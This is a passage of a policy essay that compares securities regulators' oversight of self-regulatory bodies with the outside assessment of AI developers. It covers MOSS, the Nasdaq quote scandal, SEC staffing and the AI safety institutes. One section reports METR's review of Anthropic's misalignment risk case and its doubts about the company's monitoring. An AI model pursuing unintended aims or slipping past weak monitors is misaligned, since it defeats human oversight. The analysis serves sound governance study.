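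Selway gives a slightly different account. Speaking to the Intermarket Surveillance Group, through which exchanges share information about suspicious trading, he credited the group with proposing in August 1981 to take over MOSS. But the regulator had asked the industry to make that offer: when Shad accepted the plan in a letter to the Chicago options exchange on 28 August (SEC, 1981), he thanked the exchange's president for a prompt response to “my request”.

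The exchanges had some reason to act quickly. They had formed the group early that year, a few months after Congress authorised three years of funding for MOSS. The SEC had long wanted a proper audit trail, and the prospect of a government system seems to have persuaded the exchanges to build one. If so, MOSS helped the SEC get an audit trail, even though the agency never finished the system.

In Shad's account of the deal, the exchanges promised to share data faster, write down the basic procedures for watching several markets at once, and give SEC staff access to their surveillance information. The New York Stock Exchange also promised to introduce an audit trail in stages. By the end of 1981 it would cover twenty of the stocks that had options, with the rest of those stocks added in 1982 and all its other shares in 1983. Shad wrote that the SEC could then meet its responsibilities “without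 developing a costly and largely duplicative direct surveillance system”. The SEC would keep the pilot running, partly to learn what a good industry system should do and partly as the “nucleus” of a government one if the exchanges failed.

Cost was certainly one motive for ending MOSS. In an October letter to David Stockman, the White House budget director, Shad (1981) listed its end among the likely effects of a proposed 12% cut to the SEC's spending. Another motive was Shad's belief in self-regulation. In *The SEC and the Securities Industry*, a speech to the brokers' annual convention that December, Shad (1981) said, "I believe industry can regulate itself better than the government can." The industry had criticised MOSS as costly and duplicative. In the same speech Shad forecast looser rules on how much capital brokers must hold, and acknowledged that this would make the SROs' surveillance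 more important.

The objection about duplication was largely right, although a regulator has to repeat some of somebody else's work to check it. The SEC planned for the trade watch to begin by looking for many of the same things as the SROs' systems. It would have added a view across the stock and options markets, but the exchanges were now promising to provide that themselves.

### What the SEC found when it checked

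The Intermarket Surveillance Group was still active in 2026, when regulators from many countries came to its annual conference and Selway asked for its help with new products that track American shares but trade offshore. The exchanges also improved their own surveillance after 1981. GAO reviewed 40 SEC inspection reports from 1980 to 1984 on how the SROs monitored trading. The SEC considered 94% of the faults in those reports fixed, and the SROs had resisted fewer than 2% of its findings. The fixes took anywhere from weeks to years. Under pressure from the SEC, the exchanges had begun to replace manual records with automated audit trails.

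The SEC was judging the success of its own inspections, which weakens this evidence. GAO had no legal authority to examine the SROs directly, so its auditors relied mainly on the SEC's records.

Broker inspections provided a better test. SROs examined their member firms' books and sales practices, and the SEC then examined some of the same firms and compared the results. In the 1982 financial year, the SEC found 375 violations that the SROs could have caught but missed, followed by 551 in 1983 and 528 in 1984. These figures come from visits to brokers' offices, not the searches of trading records that MOSS would have done, but the same SROs were responsible for both.

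Most of the violations they missed were minor. One SRO cited a broker that had failed to display the logo of the fund that protects customers if a firm collapses. But when officials in one SEC region reviewed the 13 firms they had referred for further investigation, they identified 32 missed violations from two of those years as “very serious”. Brokers had used high-pressure sales talks on inexperienced customers and charged excessive mark-ups on government bonds. One had left a customer-protection account $3 million short.

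The totals don't show how often the SROs failed, because GAO did not count the violations they did find. The rise after 1982 doesn't necessarily mean the SROs were getting worse, because the SEC increased these repeat examinations from 249 in 1982 to 389 in 1984, and its officials said they had become better at choosing firms likely to have problems. The officials also blamed inexperienced and poorly paid examiners at the SROs. One SRO responded by sending at least two examiners to each firm instead of one, retraining its staff and hiring people from the SEC. The repeat examinations therefore seem to have both measured the SROs' performance and made them try harder.

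Persuasion worked less well when an SRO disagreed. After an inspection in spring 1981, SEC staff judged a programme at one SRO “seriously deficient”, partly because it had failed to open or pursue investigations into possible violations. The SRO's officials thought the criticism was unfair and that they needed discretion, and more than two years later the two sides still had not agreed on what to do. The officials promised more staff and better computers only in September 1983, after a blunt letter. The SEC could have censured the SRO or gone to court, but it rarely used those powers because it thought public fights would damage investors' trust.

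The SEC was short of staff for this work. Between 1980 and 1984, the number of registered brokers grew by more than half, while the staff who oversaw the SROs shrank by 9%. Shad (1983) told senators in *Statement of John S.R. Shad, Chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission* that effective self-regulation gave investors more protection and lowered the SEC's expenses. A government that delegates technical work to save money will be tempted to save on supervision too, and that seems to have happened here.

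### The Nasdaq pricing scandal

Nasdaq was a market of dealers, and NASD, the association that ran it, also policed the dealers. A dealer offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference, or spread. Competition is supposed to keep spreads narrow. In the early 1990s dealers quoted most prices in eighths of a dollar, so the narrowest ordinary spread was 12.5 cents.

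In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz compared 1991 quotes for 100 of the most actively traded Nasdaq stocks with quotes for 100 stocks of similar price and size on the New York and American stock exchanges. They measured how often each stock's quotes ended in an odd eighth, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜, rather than an even one, such as $20¼. Dealers on the exchanges used both, but dealers in 70 of the 100 Nasdaq stocks, including Apple, almost never used odd eighths.

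If every dealer quotes only in quarters, the spread can't fall below 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes would lose at least $250 to the dealers. Competition might have halved that loss. Christie and Schultz tested more innocent explanations, such as differences in trading activity, and found that these did not explain the pattern. They raised the possibility that the dealers were tacitly colluding.

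Newspapers reported the study on 26 and 27 May 1994. On the 27th, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began using odd eighths much more often, and average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. The same happened in Intel and Apple on the next trading day. Christie and Schultz documented the change with Jeffrey Harris in a second paper. It is hard to think of a harmless reason for competing firms to change so suddenly and all together.

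In August 1996, the SEC reported that NASD had known of the pricing convention for years without investigating it properly, and that dealers had too much influence over how NASD regulated and disciplined them. NASD had also been lax about dealers who refused to trade at their own quoted prices or reported trades late. In a settlement, NASD agreed to spend another $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement. Allowing for inflation, that was roughly four times what the SEC had expected to spend on the whole of MOSS. The dealers paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits.

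This is the strongest evidence against leaving technical work to an industry body. Anyone who could buy the data could see the quotes, and two academics found the pattern by counting the fractions in them. NASD had no reason to look, because its members profited from wide spreads.

MOSS might have missed them anyway. The pilot stored Nasdaq quotes, so the SEC would have had the right data, but the trade watch looked for departures from normal trading, and avoiding odd eighths was normal. The SEC would have needed somebody with the time and curiosity to use the system for research. The regulatory analysis function was meant for that, but it had less than 5% of the development budget.

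### What industry bodies had that the SEC lacked

Defenders of the 1981 decision can fairly question whether the SEC could have made much use of MOSS. The pilot covered a small fraction of the market, the agency's staff was shrinking, and the White House wanted to cut its budget. In the 1982 financial year the SEC had 1,882 staff, its lowest level in several years according to Shad, to oversee everything from company accounts to investment funds. The New York Stock Exchange had a far larger surveillance staff. It also owned the trading floor, so it could change how its members recorded trades without waiting for the SEC to write a rule.

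The SROs' biggest advantage was probably money, because they can charge their members. The SEC's first trials of portable computers for its examiners went reasonably well, but it lacked the funds to expand them. NASD could promise $100 million for better surveillance in 1996 because the industry would pay, while an SEC chairman would have had to go to Congress before promising that sum. NASD's new software for detecting violations came out of the same period of reform.

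The SEC also got better surveillance out of the exchanges than it had before 1981, at very little cost to taxpayers, but it gave up an independent view. After the Flash Crash of 2010, it decided that it needed a complete audit trail across all the markets, which the exchanges' separate improvements had not produced in almost thirty years, but it still asked the industry to build the database.

By then surveillance had also become more concentrated, with FINRA, NASD's successor, watching about 80% of American share trading. A review that Congress ordered in its 2010 financial reforms concluded that the SEC needed to supervise FINRA much more closely, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC should step up scrutiny of Finra*. A single surveillance body can see across markets, which was the original purpose of MOSS, but any blind spot in its methods extends to most of the market.

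### Assessors inside AI companies

AI has no equivalent of FINRA. The nearest thing is a handful of outside assessors that are neither developers nor government bodies. Until the autumn of 2026, most of them did their testing from outside the companies.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, now had much the same access to the company as its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

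OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company has agreements with four organisations: METR again; Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models; and Transluce and Goodfire, which develop tools for understanding how models behave. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

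These are better terms than outside testers usually get. Testers who can only send questions to a finished model learn how it answers them, but an assessor with an employee's access may also learn which tests the company ran, what its researchers argued about, and whether the published account is fair. The freedom to publish matters just as much, because without it an assessor who finds a problem can report it only to the company.

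Developers release new models every few months, so a delay of several weeks could still hold back a finding until after the decision it should have influenced. An agreed scope covers only the problems that both sides thought of in advance, and nobody would have listed the Nasdaq dealers' habit. Much depends on how OpenAI and Anthropic use these rights in a case that embarrasses them, and both arrangements are too new for us to know.

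Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, the officials who work full-time inside large American banks. The comparison helps explain the staff's access but overstates their power. Bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't send them away, whereas METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation and no law requires Anthropic to let them stay.

Stationing supervisors inside banks did not guarantee tough oversight either. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim reported in 2009 that they had been too deferential to the banks. Although they had legal powers and government salaries, they found it hard to challenge the people they saw every day.

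Assessors' independence from the companies varies too. METR has had a policy of taking no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, is a commercial company partly owned by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, which invested in it in 2025. That probably makes Goodfire less likely to flatter OpenAI, but a competitor's investment is an odd reason to trust an assessor.

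### METR's review of Anthropic

The best evidence so far of what an outside assessor can do is METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026. METR examined whether the evidence supported Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developers did not intend.

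A developer can defend such a claim on several grounds. The model may be incapable of causing a catastrophe, its training may have given it acceptable aims so that it wouldn't try, or the company's monitoring and other safeguards may be good enough to stop it. It matters which ground the company relies on, because a model that is harmless only because it lacks ability will stop being harmless as Anthropic improves it.

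METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited, and much less because of the alignment training and safeguards. METR called Anthropic's risk report “far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment” and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. METR thus agreed with the conclusion without accepting that Anthropic had shown it, and that agreement may not hold for the next model.

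METR had also seen examples that do not appear in the public version, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official who had read only the published material would therefore have formed too favourable a view, and could not have known this.

METR deserves credit for criticising a company that controls its access, and Anthropic for allowing the criticism to be published. NASD never published similar criticism of its dealers. But Anthropic has presented itself since its founding as the developer most concerned with safety, so it had more to lose than most companies by suppressing a critical review. A voluntary system lets developers refuse outside review, and one with less of a reputation to protect might decline to invite an assessor as independent as METR.

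### Who checks the assessors

No American agency supervises METR or the other assessors. The licensing bills in Congress would create an official to do so, but for now the checks are informal. Other researchers can criticise a published review, and OpenAI's four assessors may notice one another's mistakes where their scopes overlap. But METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so an error in its methods could affect judgements about two of the leading developers at once, much as a gap in FINRA's oversight would affect most American share trading.

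Outside researchers are a weaker check on AI assessments than they were in the Nasdaq case. Christie and Schultz could buy dealers' quotes without anyone's permission, but the logs, internal tests and withheld examples behind a judgement about an AI model belong to the developer. An academic who suspects that METR has been too generous to Anthropic, or too harsh, can read METR's reasoning but can't redo the work.

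Somebody with access therefore has to do the checking, and the SEC's repeat examinations of brokers are a reasonable model. A public body could check only a few conclusions from each review, obtaining the evidence behind them, including any withheld from the public, and having its own staff try to reach the same result. For METR's finding about Anthropic's monitoring, staff might read the withheld examples and then test whether the monitors catch similar behaviour. The body should also occasionally examine something outside the assessor's agreed scope. The SEC could make its checks because it had a legal right to enter a broker's office, and an AI regulator would need a comparable right.

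This would take far fewer people than assessing every model from scratch, but they would need to be about as skilled as the assessors. An inspector who knows only whether METR followed its own procedures could not tell whether those procedures could detect a misaligned model, which is the point on which METR doubted Anthropic.

The SEC's record suggests how small a team is too small to oversee industry bodies. In the 1980s the branch that inspected the compliance programmes of self-regulatory organisations (SROs) never had more than five people, fewer than METR has at Anthropic. Many were inexperienced, and the branch relied heavily on the SROs' own statistics because it couldn't send enough staff to check on site. According to GAO, between 1981 and 1984 it completed and formally reported a routine inspection of just one programme at the New York Stock Exchange, the most important body it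 oversaw. People kept leaving, and the branch spent 1982 and 1983 rebuilding its knowledge of how the exchange worked. One SRO wrote in January 1983 to ask what inspectors had found there in 1981 and 1982, and got no answer until it asked again in late 1984.

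## Can public bodies hire and keep the experts?

The SEC branch that inspected the exchanges kept losing staff in the early 1980s, and by the late 1990s the whole agency had the same problem. More than 1,000 employees, about a third of the staff, left between 1998 and 2000, according to GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2001). Over 500 of them were lawyers. Turnover among lawyers, accountants and examiners averaged 15% in 2000, more than twice the rate in comparable government jobs. In 2001, the SEC had 280 vacancies.

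### What higher pay did for the SEC

SEC officials mostly blamed pay. Their staff often earned 50% less than people in similar private jobs, and 18% to 39% less than staff at other federal financial regulators. Congress had exempted several of those regulators from the ordinary federal pay scale in 1989, after a savings bank crisis.

GAO surveyed current and former staff, and 78% of those who had left said pay was a somewhat or very important reason. Many also complained about poor chances of promotion, which limited their pay too. Most staff liked the work, but one who wrote "I love my job here" still expected to leave once law-school loans came due.

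In 2002 Congress exempted the SEC from the ordinary federal pay scale and let it match the pay at other financial regulators. By 2005 staff turnover had fallen to 7.5%. In a later update to *SEC Operations* (2002), GAO attributed the drop to the new pay, extra funding and positions from 2003, and faster procedures for hiring accountants, examiners and lawyers.

Higher pay probably helped, but it's hard to say how much of the fall it caused. Private employers were hiring freely in 2000, at the peak of the dot-com boom, and many of those jobs disappeared over the next two years. The SEC also made working hours more flexible at about the same time.

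The best evidence that pay helped the SEC keep its staff is that fewer people left even though staff had become less happy with how they were managed. For its *Securities and Exchange Commission Human Capital Survey* (2004), GAO put almost the same questions as in 2001 to 388 lawyers, accountants and examiners, leaving out anyone who had joined in the previous three years. They were significantly happier with their pay and flexible hours than staff had been in 2001, but less happy with their supervisors, the way management communicated and the appraisal system.

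The SEC's experience is fairly encouraging for AI oversight. Its pay caught up with that of other regulators and turnover halved, even though it never came close to matching private pay and said it could not hope to.

The exemption let the SEC raise pay but did not guarantee the funding for it. The SEC (2011) told Congress that frozen or shrinking budgets from 2005 to 2007 had forced it to cut its staff by 10%, and its spending on new computer systems fell by about half between 2005 and 2009. Salaries and benefits now take up about 70% of the agency's budget, so when the budget does not grow, raising pay means employing fewer people.

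### Madoff and the wrong kind of expertise

In December 2008 Bernard Madoff confessed to running a multi-billion-dollar Ponzi scheme, which pays existing investors with new investors' money. The SEC had received six substantive complaints since 1992 and had carried out two investigations and three examinations. The agency's inspector general explained to the Senate how all five missed the fraud (Kotz, 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*).

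Madoff claimed to trade shares and options on a huge scale, so the obvious check was to ask someone else whether the trades had happened. In 1992 the examiners looked at records from the central depository that tracks who holds which shares, but they got those records from Madoff. In 2004 or 2005 another team drafted a letter asking NASD for trading data but never sent it, because the data would have taken too long to review. A third team asked a financial institution about Madoff's trades, was told there had been no activity in the account, and did not follow up.

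Inspector general Kotz found that the teams were relatively inexperienced and that the enforcement staff were “confused about certain critical and fundamental aspects” of Madoff's operations. *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled and Bungled and Bungled and Bungled*, by the law firm Cooley, quotes his finding that some teams consisted entirely of lawyers with little experience of share and options trading. One team looked for front-running (trading ahead of customers' orders) because, its supervisor said, “that was the area of expertise for my crew.” An outside review for the inspector general (SEC, 2009) concluded that examiners did not understand how Madoff was supposed to be executing and settling his trades.

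Some of these failures happened as turnover reached its new low. Higher pay had helped the SEC keep lawyers, accountants and examiners, but to catch Madoff it needed people who knew that the options market was too small for the trades he described. Turnover is therefore a poor measure of expertise. An AI office could keep all its lawyers for ten years and still be unable to tell whether a developer had tested its model properly.

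Kotz was considering recommending that the SEC assign cases to people who knew the subject, give applicants practical exercises before hiring them, and train examiners alongside its economists in how to use trading databases. More experts would not have fixed everything, though. Two SEC offices examined Madoff at the same time, and neither knew about the other's examination until Madoff told one of them.

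### The economists

In 2009 the SEC merged its chief economist's office with its risk-assessment office to form a new division for economics and data. *Increased Role for Economics at the SEC*, an early description by Economists Incorporated, gives the division 60 people. In 2012 the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, planned to hire 20 more economists within months and another 20 the next year, Compliance Week reported. By May 2023 the division had more than 170 staff, including over 100 economists with doctorates, according to its head at the time (Wachter 2023, *Statement of Jessica Wachter*).

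The SEC's economists and data scientists help identify violations, calculate how much investors lost, and testify in court. They also build machine-learning tools for the rest of the agency. The office that supports investigations and trials grew from 9 people to 26 in three years, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Names Associate Director in the Division of Economic and Risk Analysis*.

The SEC hired large numbers of quantitative experts once it decided to. Much of the pressure to hire them came from critics who had long accused it of underestimating the cost of its rules, rather than from the Madoff scandal. The SEC had once estimated that complying with part of a 2002 accounting law would cost less than $100,000 per company, but most large companies ended up spending millions. Many of the new economists therefore analyse the costs and benefits of proposed rules. Part of the SEC's in-house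 expertise thus exists because of people who wanted to restrain the agency. Some of CAISI's supporters similarly hope that government experts will help remove rules.

AI offices will find this harder to copy. Many economists with doctorates work in universities, where a regulator's salary is attractive. Wachter, for example, had taught finance for more than 20 years. But AI developers can offer university researchers far more than any regulator could pay.

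### Two good decades, then 2025

By 2024 the SEC ranked fourth of 25 midsize agencies in an annual survey of the best places to work in the federal government, up from 19th in 2012. It had carried out all 11 recommendations GAO had made about its personnel management since 2013. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Final Management Letter* (2025) found that attrition had been consistently low for 13 years and that about 95% of managers were satisfied with their new recruits. The main complaint was about appraisals, which rated everyone as either an "accomplished performer" or "unacceptable". In 2022, 56% of employees told GAO that these ratings did not meaningfully distinguish good work from bad.

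According to the inspector general's figures, 12,967 people applied to the SEC in the 2023 financial year after seeing a post on the government's main jobs website, and it hired 120 of them, or about one in 108. It hired 65 of the 1,050 who had heard about a job from a friend at the agency, or about one in 16. Friends of staff may have had an unfair advantage, but they probably also had a better idea of the work. If good employees attract others, losing them makes it harder for an agency to hire replacements.

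GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) counted 871 departures from the SEC in the year to September 2025, about 18% of a workforce of 4,907. By January 2026, about 4,000 people remained. The SEC said it had dismissed nobody in response to the Trump administration's orders. Most of those who left had accepted government offers of early retirement, a buyout, or several months' paid leave before resigning. Employees with 20 or more years of service were especially likely to take a buyout.

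The SEC division that supervises exchanges and other self-regulatory organisations lost 22% of its staff. The economics division lost 12%, the smallest share of any main division. The agency could replace almost no one because it had frozen hiring in late 2023 to save money, and the president then froze hiring across the government.

Of 61 SEC employees whom GAO interviewed, 33 said that departing colleagues had taken unique knowledge or specialist expertise with them. One said that colleagues who accepted the resignation offer had gone within seven days. Another described "single points of failure", subjects that only one person properly understood. The 61 were not a representative sample, but SEC managers also found gaps in expertise. The new chairman wanted rules for cryptocurrencies, and few employees knew about both them and rule-writing.

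For two decades, a special pay scale helped the SEC compete with law firms for staff, but it did not protect the agency from a president who wanted a smaller workforce.

### Moving between regulator and industry

People who join a regulator from the companies it oversees, or from the law firms that defend them, bring knowledge it could hardly get otherwise. But staff also often leave for the same employers. The worry is that officials will go easy on a future employer, and that those who have left will use what they know against their old agency. *Dangerous Liaisons*, by the campaign group POGO, describes former SEC employees helping companies to influence new rules, counter investigations and soften penalties.

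An official who wants a job in industry could also have the opposite incentive. Law firms want good lawyers, and an SEC lawyer can show ability by winning difficult cases. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, tested these two possibilities by following the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 enforcement actions between 1990 and 2007, all concerning misstated company accounts.

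A study of SEC lawyers measured the toughness of enforcement by the share of losses collected as damages, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the chief executive was a defendant. Enforcement was tougher on all three measures when the SEC lawyer later joined a firm that defended clients against the SEC, according to an early version of the study described in IR Magazine's *Companies defended by former SEC lawyers may suffer greater penalties, study shows*. Firms that hired many former SEC lawyers got no better treatment for their clients.

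That is evidence against the crudest version of the worry, but it isn't strong. In *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"*, Hayes (2015) questioned how the study measured the lawyers' incentives and the quality of oversight, and thought its limitations too great for meaningful conclusions. Able lawyers may both win more and get better job offers, whatever their motives. The study also covers only cases that the SEC brought, so it would miss a lawyer who dropped an investigation as a favour to a future employer. Michael Smallberg of POGO did not dispute the findings but told The New York Times, in *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, that no single study could track every way the revolving door might matter.

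Companies may influence regulators without striking a bargain. An article in ProMarket points out that SEC lawyers deal constantly with defence lawyers and hardly ever with the lawyers who sue companies on behalf of investors, so they may come to share the defence side's outlook. Comparing SEC lawyers with one another would not reveal an attitude they all shared.

The SEC missed Madoff's fraud more because its staff were inexperienced than because they had connections to him. One SEC official who had worked on an examination of Madoff's firm later married Madoff's niece, but the agency's inspector general, David Kotz, found no evidence that this or any other relationship had influenced the staff's work.

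AI offices already depend on people from industry. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for UK AISI, Jade Leung came to it from OpenAI, and Simon Möller moved from Google to the EU AI Office. Nobody seems to have measured how such moves affect AI oversight, and the offices are so new that few people have yet returned to industry. If deHaan and colleagues are right, officials' hopes of a job in industry do the least harm when their good work is public, because future employers can see it. A government tester who isn't allowed to publish the serious flaws they find in a model has less to gain from being thorough. ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research.

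### Three AI offices compared

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, gives the fullest comparison of UK AISI and the EU AI Office. More recent British figures come from the annual report of the institute's parent department, DSIT (2026), and from the AI Security Institute's job advert for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. Much less is public about CAISI's staff, so some of the American entries describe general federal rules, based on LawAI's report *Building AI Surge Capacity*.

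| | UK AISI | EU AI Office | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 250 (August 2025) | Over 125 (autumn 2025), with 40 contract agents being recruited (August 2026) | No official count; “tiny”, according to ABC News (November 2026) |
| Technical staff | About 90 (August 2025); over 100 (July 2026) | Most of a safety unit of over 40 (2026) | No official count |
| Budget | £66 million a year (2026) | €46.5 million (reported 2025) | $10 million a year, or $15 million with a loan (2026) |
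| Top advertised or permitted pay | £145,000 (August 2026) | About $120,000, lightly taxed (2025) | $195,200 on the ordinary federal scale (2025) |
| Nationality | Nearly all nationalities for many technical posts (2025) | EU citizens only (2025) | Only US citizens can get a security clearance (LawAI, undated) |
| Time to hire | No official figure | Several months (2025) | Three to six months by fast federal routes (LawAI, undated) |

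Accounts of the American budget differ because only some include the loan. ABC News leaves it out and puts the budget at about one-eighth of the British one. At $1.35 to the pound, Britain's £66 million is about $89 million, so CAISI's budget is roughly a ninth of that without the loan and a sixth with it. The administration's request of $27 million for 2027 would raise it to about 30% of the British figure.

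The European budget is harder to compare. Transformer compares the €46.5 million with the British institute's initial £100 million, but neither seems to be an annual figure.

The EU's headcount is also uncertain. Nair (2026), in *The Enforcement Desk*, estimates that the 40 new contract agents will bring the office to about 165 people, apparently by adding them to the 2025 total of 125. Press coverage of the Commission's reply to Parliament gave a total of 140, which would mean about 180 after the new hires. The new posts include legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals as well as technologists, so the number of people who can test a model will rise by fewer than 40. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 people.

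### The gap with developers' pay

At the same exchange rate, UK AISI's top salary of £145,000 is about $196,000, almost exactly the ceiling of the ordinary American pay scale. That is about 40% of the median for software engineers at leading AI companies, which Salvador and colleagues put at $500,000. The EU AI Office's best advertised salaries are about a quarter of that median, although EU staff pay very little tax. Transformer reports that technical workers at the top companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, and that a few have received packages worth hundreds of millions.

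The SEC lost a third of its staff in three years, at a time when its officials were complaining about a 50% pay gap. The gap between UK AISI's pay and that of a typical engineer at a leading developer is somewhat larger, and the gap with the most sought-after researchers is far larger. If pay alone decided who took these jobs, the institute would have almost no staff, so other reasons for taking or refusing them must matter a good deal.

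### Shares, clearances and slow recruitment

AI companies pay their employees partly in equity, and an official who owns part of a company has a personal interest in its test results. Federal conflict-of-interest rules therefore tend to make recruits sell their equity or stay out of decisions that affect the company. Neither works well for AI oversight. There are so few frontier developers that bad news about one often helps the others, so an official who had to stay out of every decision affecting one company might have little left to do. Selling can be expensive or impractical when the company is private.

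LawAI thinks people would be especially unwilling to sell their shares for a short period of government service. Restrictions on former officials can also interfere with their careers long after they leave. LawAI still accepts that these conflict-of-interest rules serve a vital purpose, and it would be odd to relax them for people whose job is to oversee the companies they made their money from.

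Some AI testing involves secret information about weapons or hacking, so the people doing it need security clearance. The United States does not clear foreign citizens, who make up a large share of the country's best AI researchers. Americans usually wait several months for Secret clearance and from six months to more than a year for the highest level. Some agencies overlook drug use from several years ago, but others tolerate almost none, which puts off some applicants from Silicon Valley. When a cleared employee moves to another agency, the new agency may take weeks or months to accept the clearance.

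Ordinary recruitment is also slow, and models can improve a good deal in the months it takes. Nearly half of the SEC's hiring actions took 100 business days or more, according to an inspector general's review described in The Block's *Government report* (2022). The SEC's measure of hiring time also left out the start of the process and the wait before a recruit's first day. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that candidates for the EU AI Office have taken other jobs while they waited. Applications to be the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty the following autumn, as was the post of head of the safety unit.

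The EU also recruits from a small pool. Everyone at the Commission must be an EU citizen, and the office is under informal pressure to balance all 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said many of the best European experts move to the United States for higher pay or prefer cities such as London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels.

LawAI concludes that the US government could not afford to keep hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries, and proposes a reserve of experts from companies, universities and nonprofits. They would get security clearances in advance, train together, and leave their normal jobs only in a crisis. This would suit an emergency such as the theft of a model's weights, when developers and the government mostly want the same thing. For routine oversight, however, it has the same conflict of interest as the part-time reserve that Salvador and colleagues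 propose.

### How UK AISI recruits faster

The British institute started with several exemptions that its counterparts lack. Ian Hogarth, its chair, told Transformer that the government had freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy so that it could operate like one of the "great startups within government".

The most important exemption is probably the one on pay. In the AI Security Institute advert, someone at the top level gets a civil-service salary of £74,605 and a "technical allowance" of £70,395, which is almost half the total. At the lowest level, the allowance adds at least £25,150 to a salary of £39,850. The government has a standard pay framework for digital and data specialists, but the institute places this job outside it because the work requires expertise in frontier AI. The institute also pays a pension contribution of 28.97% of the basic salary, or about £21,600 at the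 top level.

Its nationality rules are looser too, as the advert says the institute may be able to hire people of any nationality. But the job requires security clearance, and applicants for clearance should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years. A French researcher who has spent ten years in London would therefore have a better chance than a British one who has just returned from San Francisco.

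Applicants send a CV and a note of up to 500 words, and the institute reviews applications as they arrive. Applicants later do a practical exercise and discuss it with someone who already does the job. This is close to what Kotz wanted for SEC examiners. It also deals with a problem LawAI found in American agencies, where hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to judge candidates.

These exemptions do not explain the whole difference between London and Brussels. Google DeepMind is based in London, so the institute has plenty of suitable people nearby. The institute is also a research organisation, while much of the EU office's work is enforcing a law, which many researchers would find less attractive. Still, at least two people moved from the EU office to UK AISI in 2025.

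Besides money, UK AISI mostly offers access and influence. Its staff can study unreleased models from several competing companies, while a researcher at Anthropic can study Anthropic's own. The institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by the spring of 2026, according to DSIT. The advert also offers plenty of computing power, "direct lines to No. 10", opportunities to publish, and freedom from commercial pressure. No developer can offer all of that. But much of it depends on the companies, and if they stopped sharing their models, the institute would know less and be a less interesting place to work.

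American experience also suggests that many people want to work on AI in government. After President Biden ordered a hiring drive in October 2023, two government fellowship programmes received more than 2,500 applications for AI-related posts in two weeks, according to the Executive Office of the President's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024). The US Digital Service, a team of technologists in the White House, drew 3,109 new applicants and hired 23. Agencies hired more than 150 people for AI-related work in five months. Most of these jobs involved using AI in government or making policy, so the figures are weak evidence of how many applicants could have tested a frontier model.

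In a small survey for the same report, about half of the employees who replied said they lacked the data, software or computing power to build, test or audit AI. Recruits who have taken a pay cut to do interesting work are unlikely to stay if they can't do that work.

CAISI could in principle offer recruits much of what UK AISI does, since developers show it their models too. But ABC News reports that staff have left, that the centre has had no permanent leader since the last one resigned, and that officials have been asked to report informally to the White House. A larger budget would let the centre make better offers, but some researchers might accept half of what a developer pays in return for influence and the freedom to publish, and they would also want to know whether the job still came with either.

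## Do regulators stay in control when vendors build their tools?

A regulator that cannot hire enough programmers can buy software from a company that has them. Every agency does this to some extent, and routine purchases such as laptops raise little concern. But a supplier that builds and runs a regulator's main surveillance tool may become the only one who understands it. The companies best able to build such a tool also tend to work in the industry the regulator would use it to monitor.

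Whether a regulator stays in control after a purchase depends mostly on who owns the data, who can read the code, who can switch supplier, and whether the regulator also oversees the supplier or the supplier's owners. The SEC's two main market-data systems, MIDAS and CAT, have caused it trouble for different reasons.

### MIDAS and its suppliers

The SEC began using MIDAS in 2013, after the Flash Crash showed how little its staff could see of the orders behind each trade. The system combines the public tape with the detailed feeds that each exchange sells. The SEC says MIDAS collects about 1 billion records a day from 13 stock exchanges, each timestamped to the microsecond. These records cover posted orders, order changes, cancellations and trades. MIDAS also collects data on off-exchange trades, options and futures.

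With these records, SEC staff could for the first time routinely rebuild the full queue of displayed orders for a share at any moment. In the spoofing example above, they would see orders to buy 50,000 shares appear below the best price and then vanish. They could also see trades of fewer than 100 shares, most of which the tape left out when MIDAS began. They could analyze 100 billion records at a time, covering thousands of stocks over as long as a year, to work out how long quotes last or how many orders end in a trade. Sophisticated trading firms had been able to do this for years.

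MIDAS is better for studying the market than for catching people who break its rules. The exchanges' feeds don't show which brokers an order passed through before it reached the exchange. They also don't name the customer behind it, so an investigator could see the spoofer's orders without learning who placed them.

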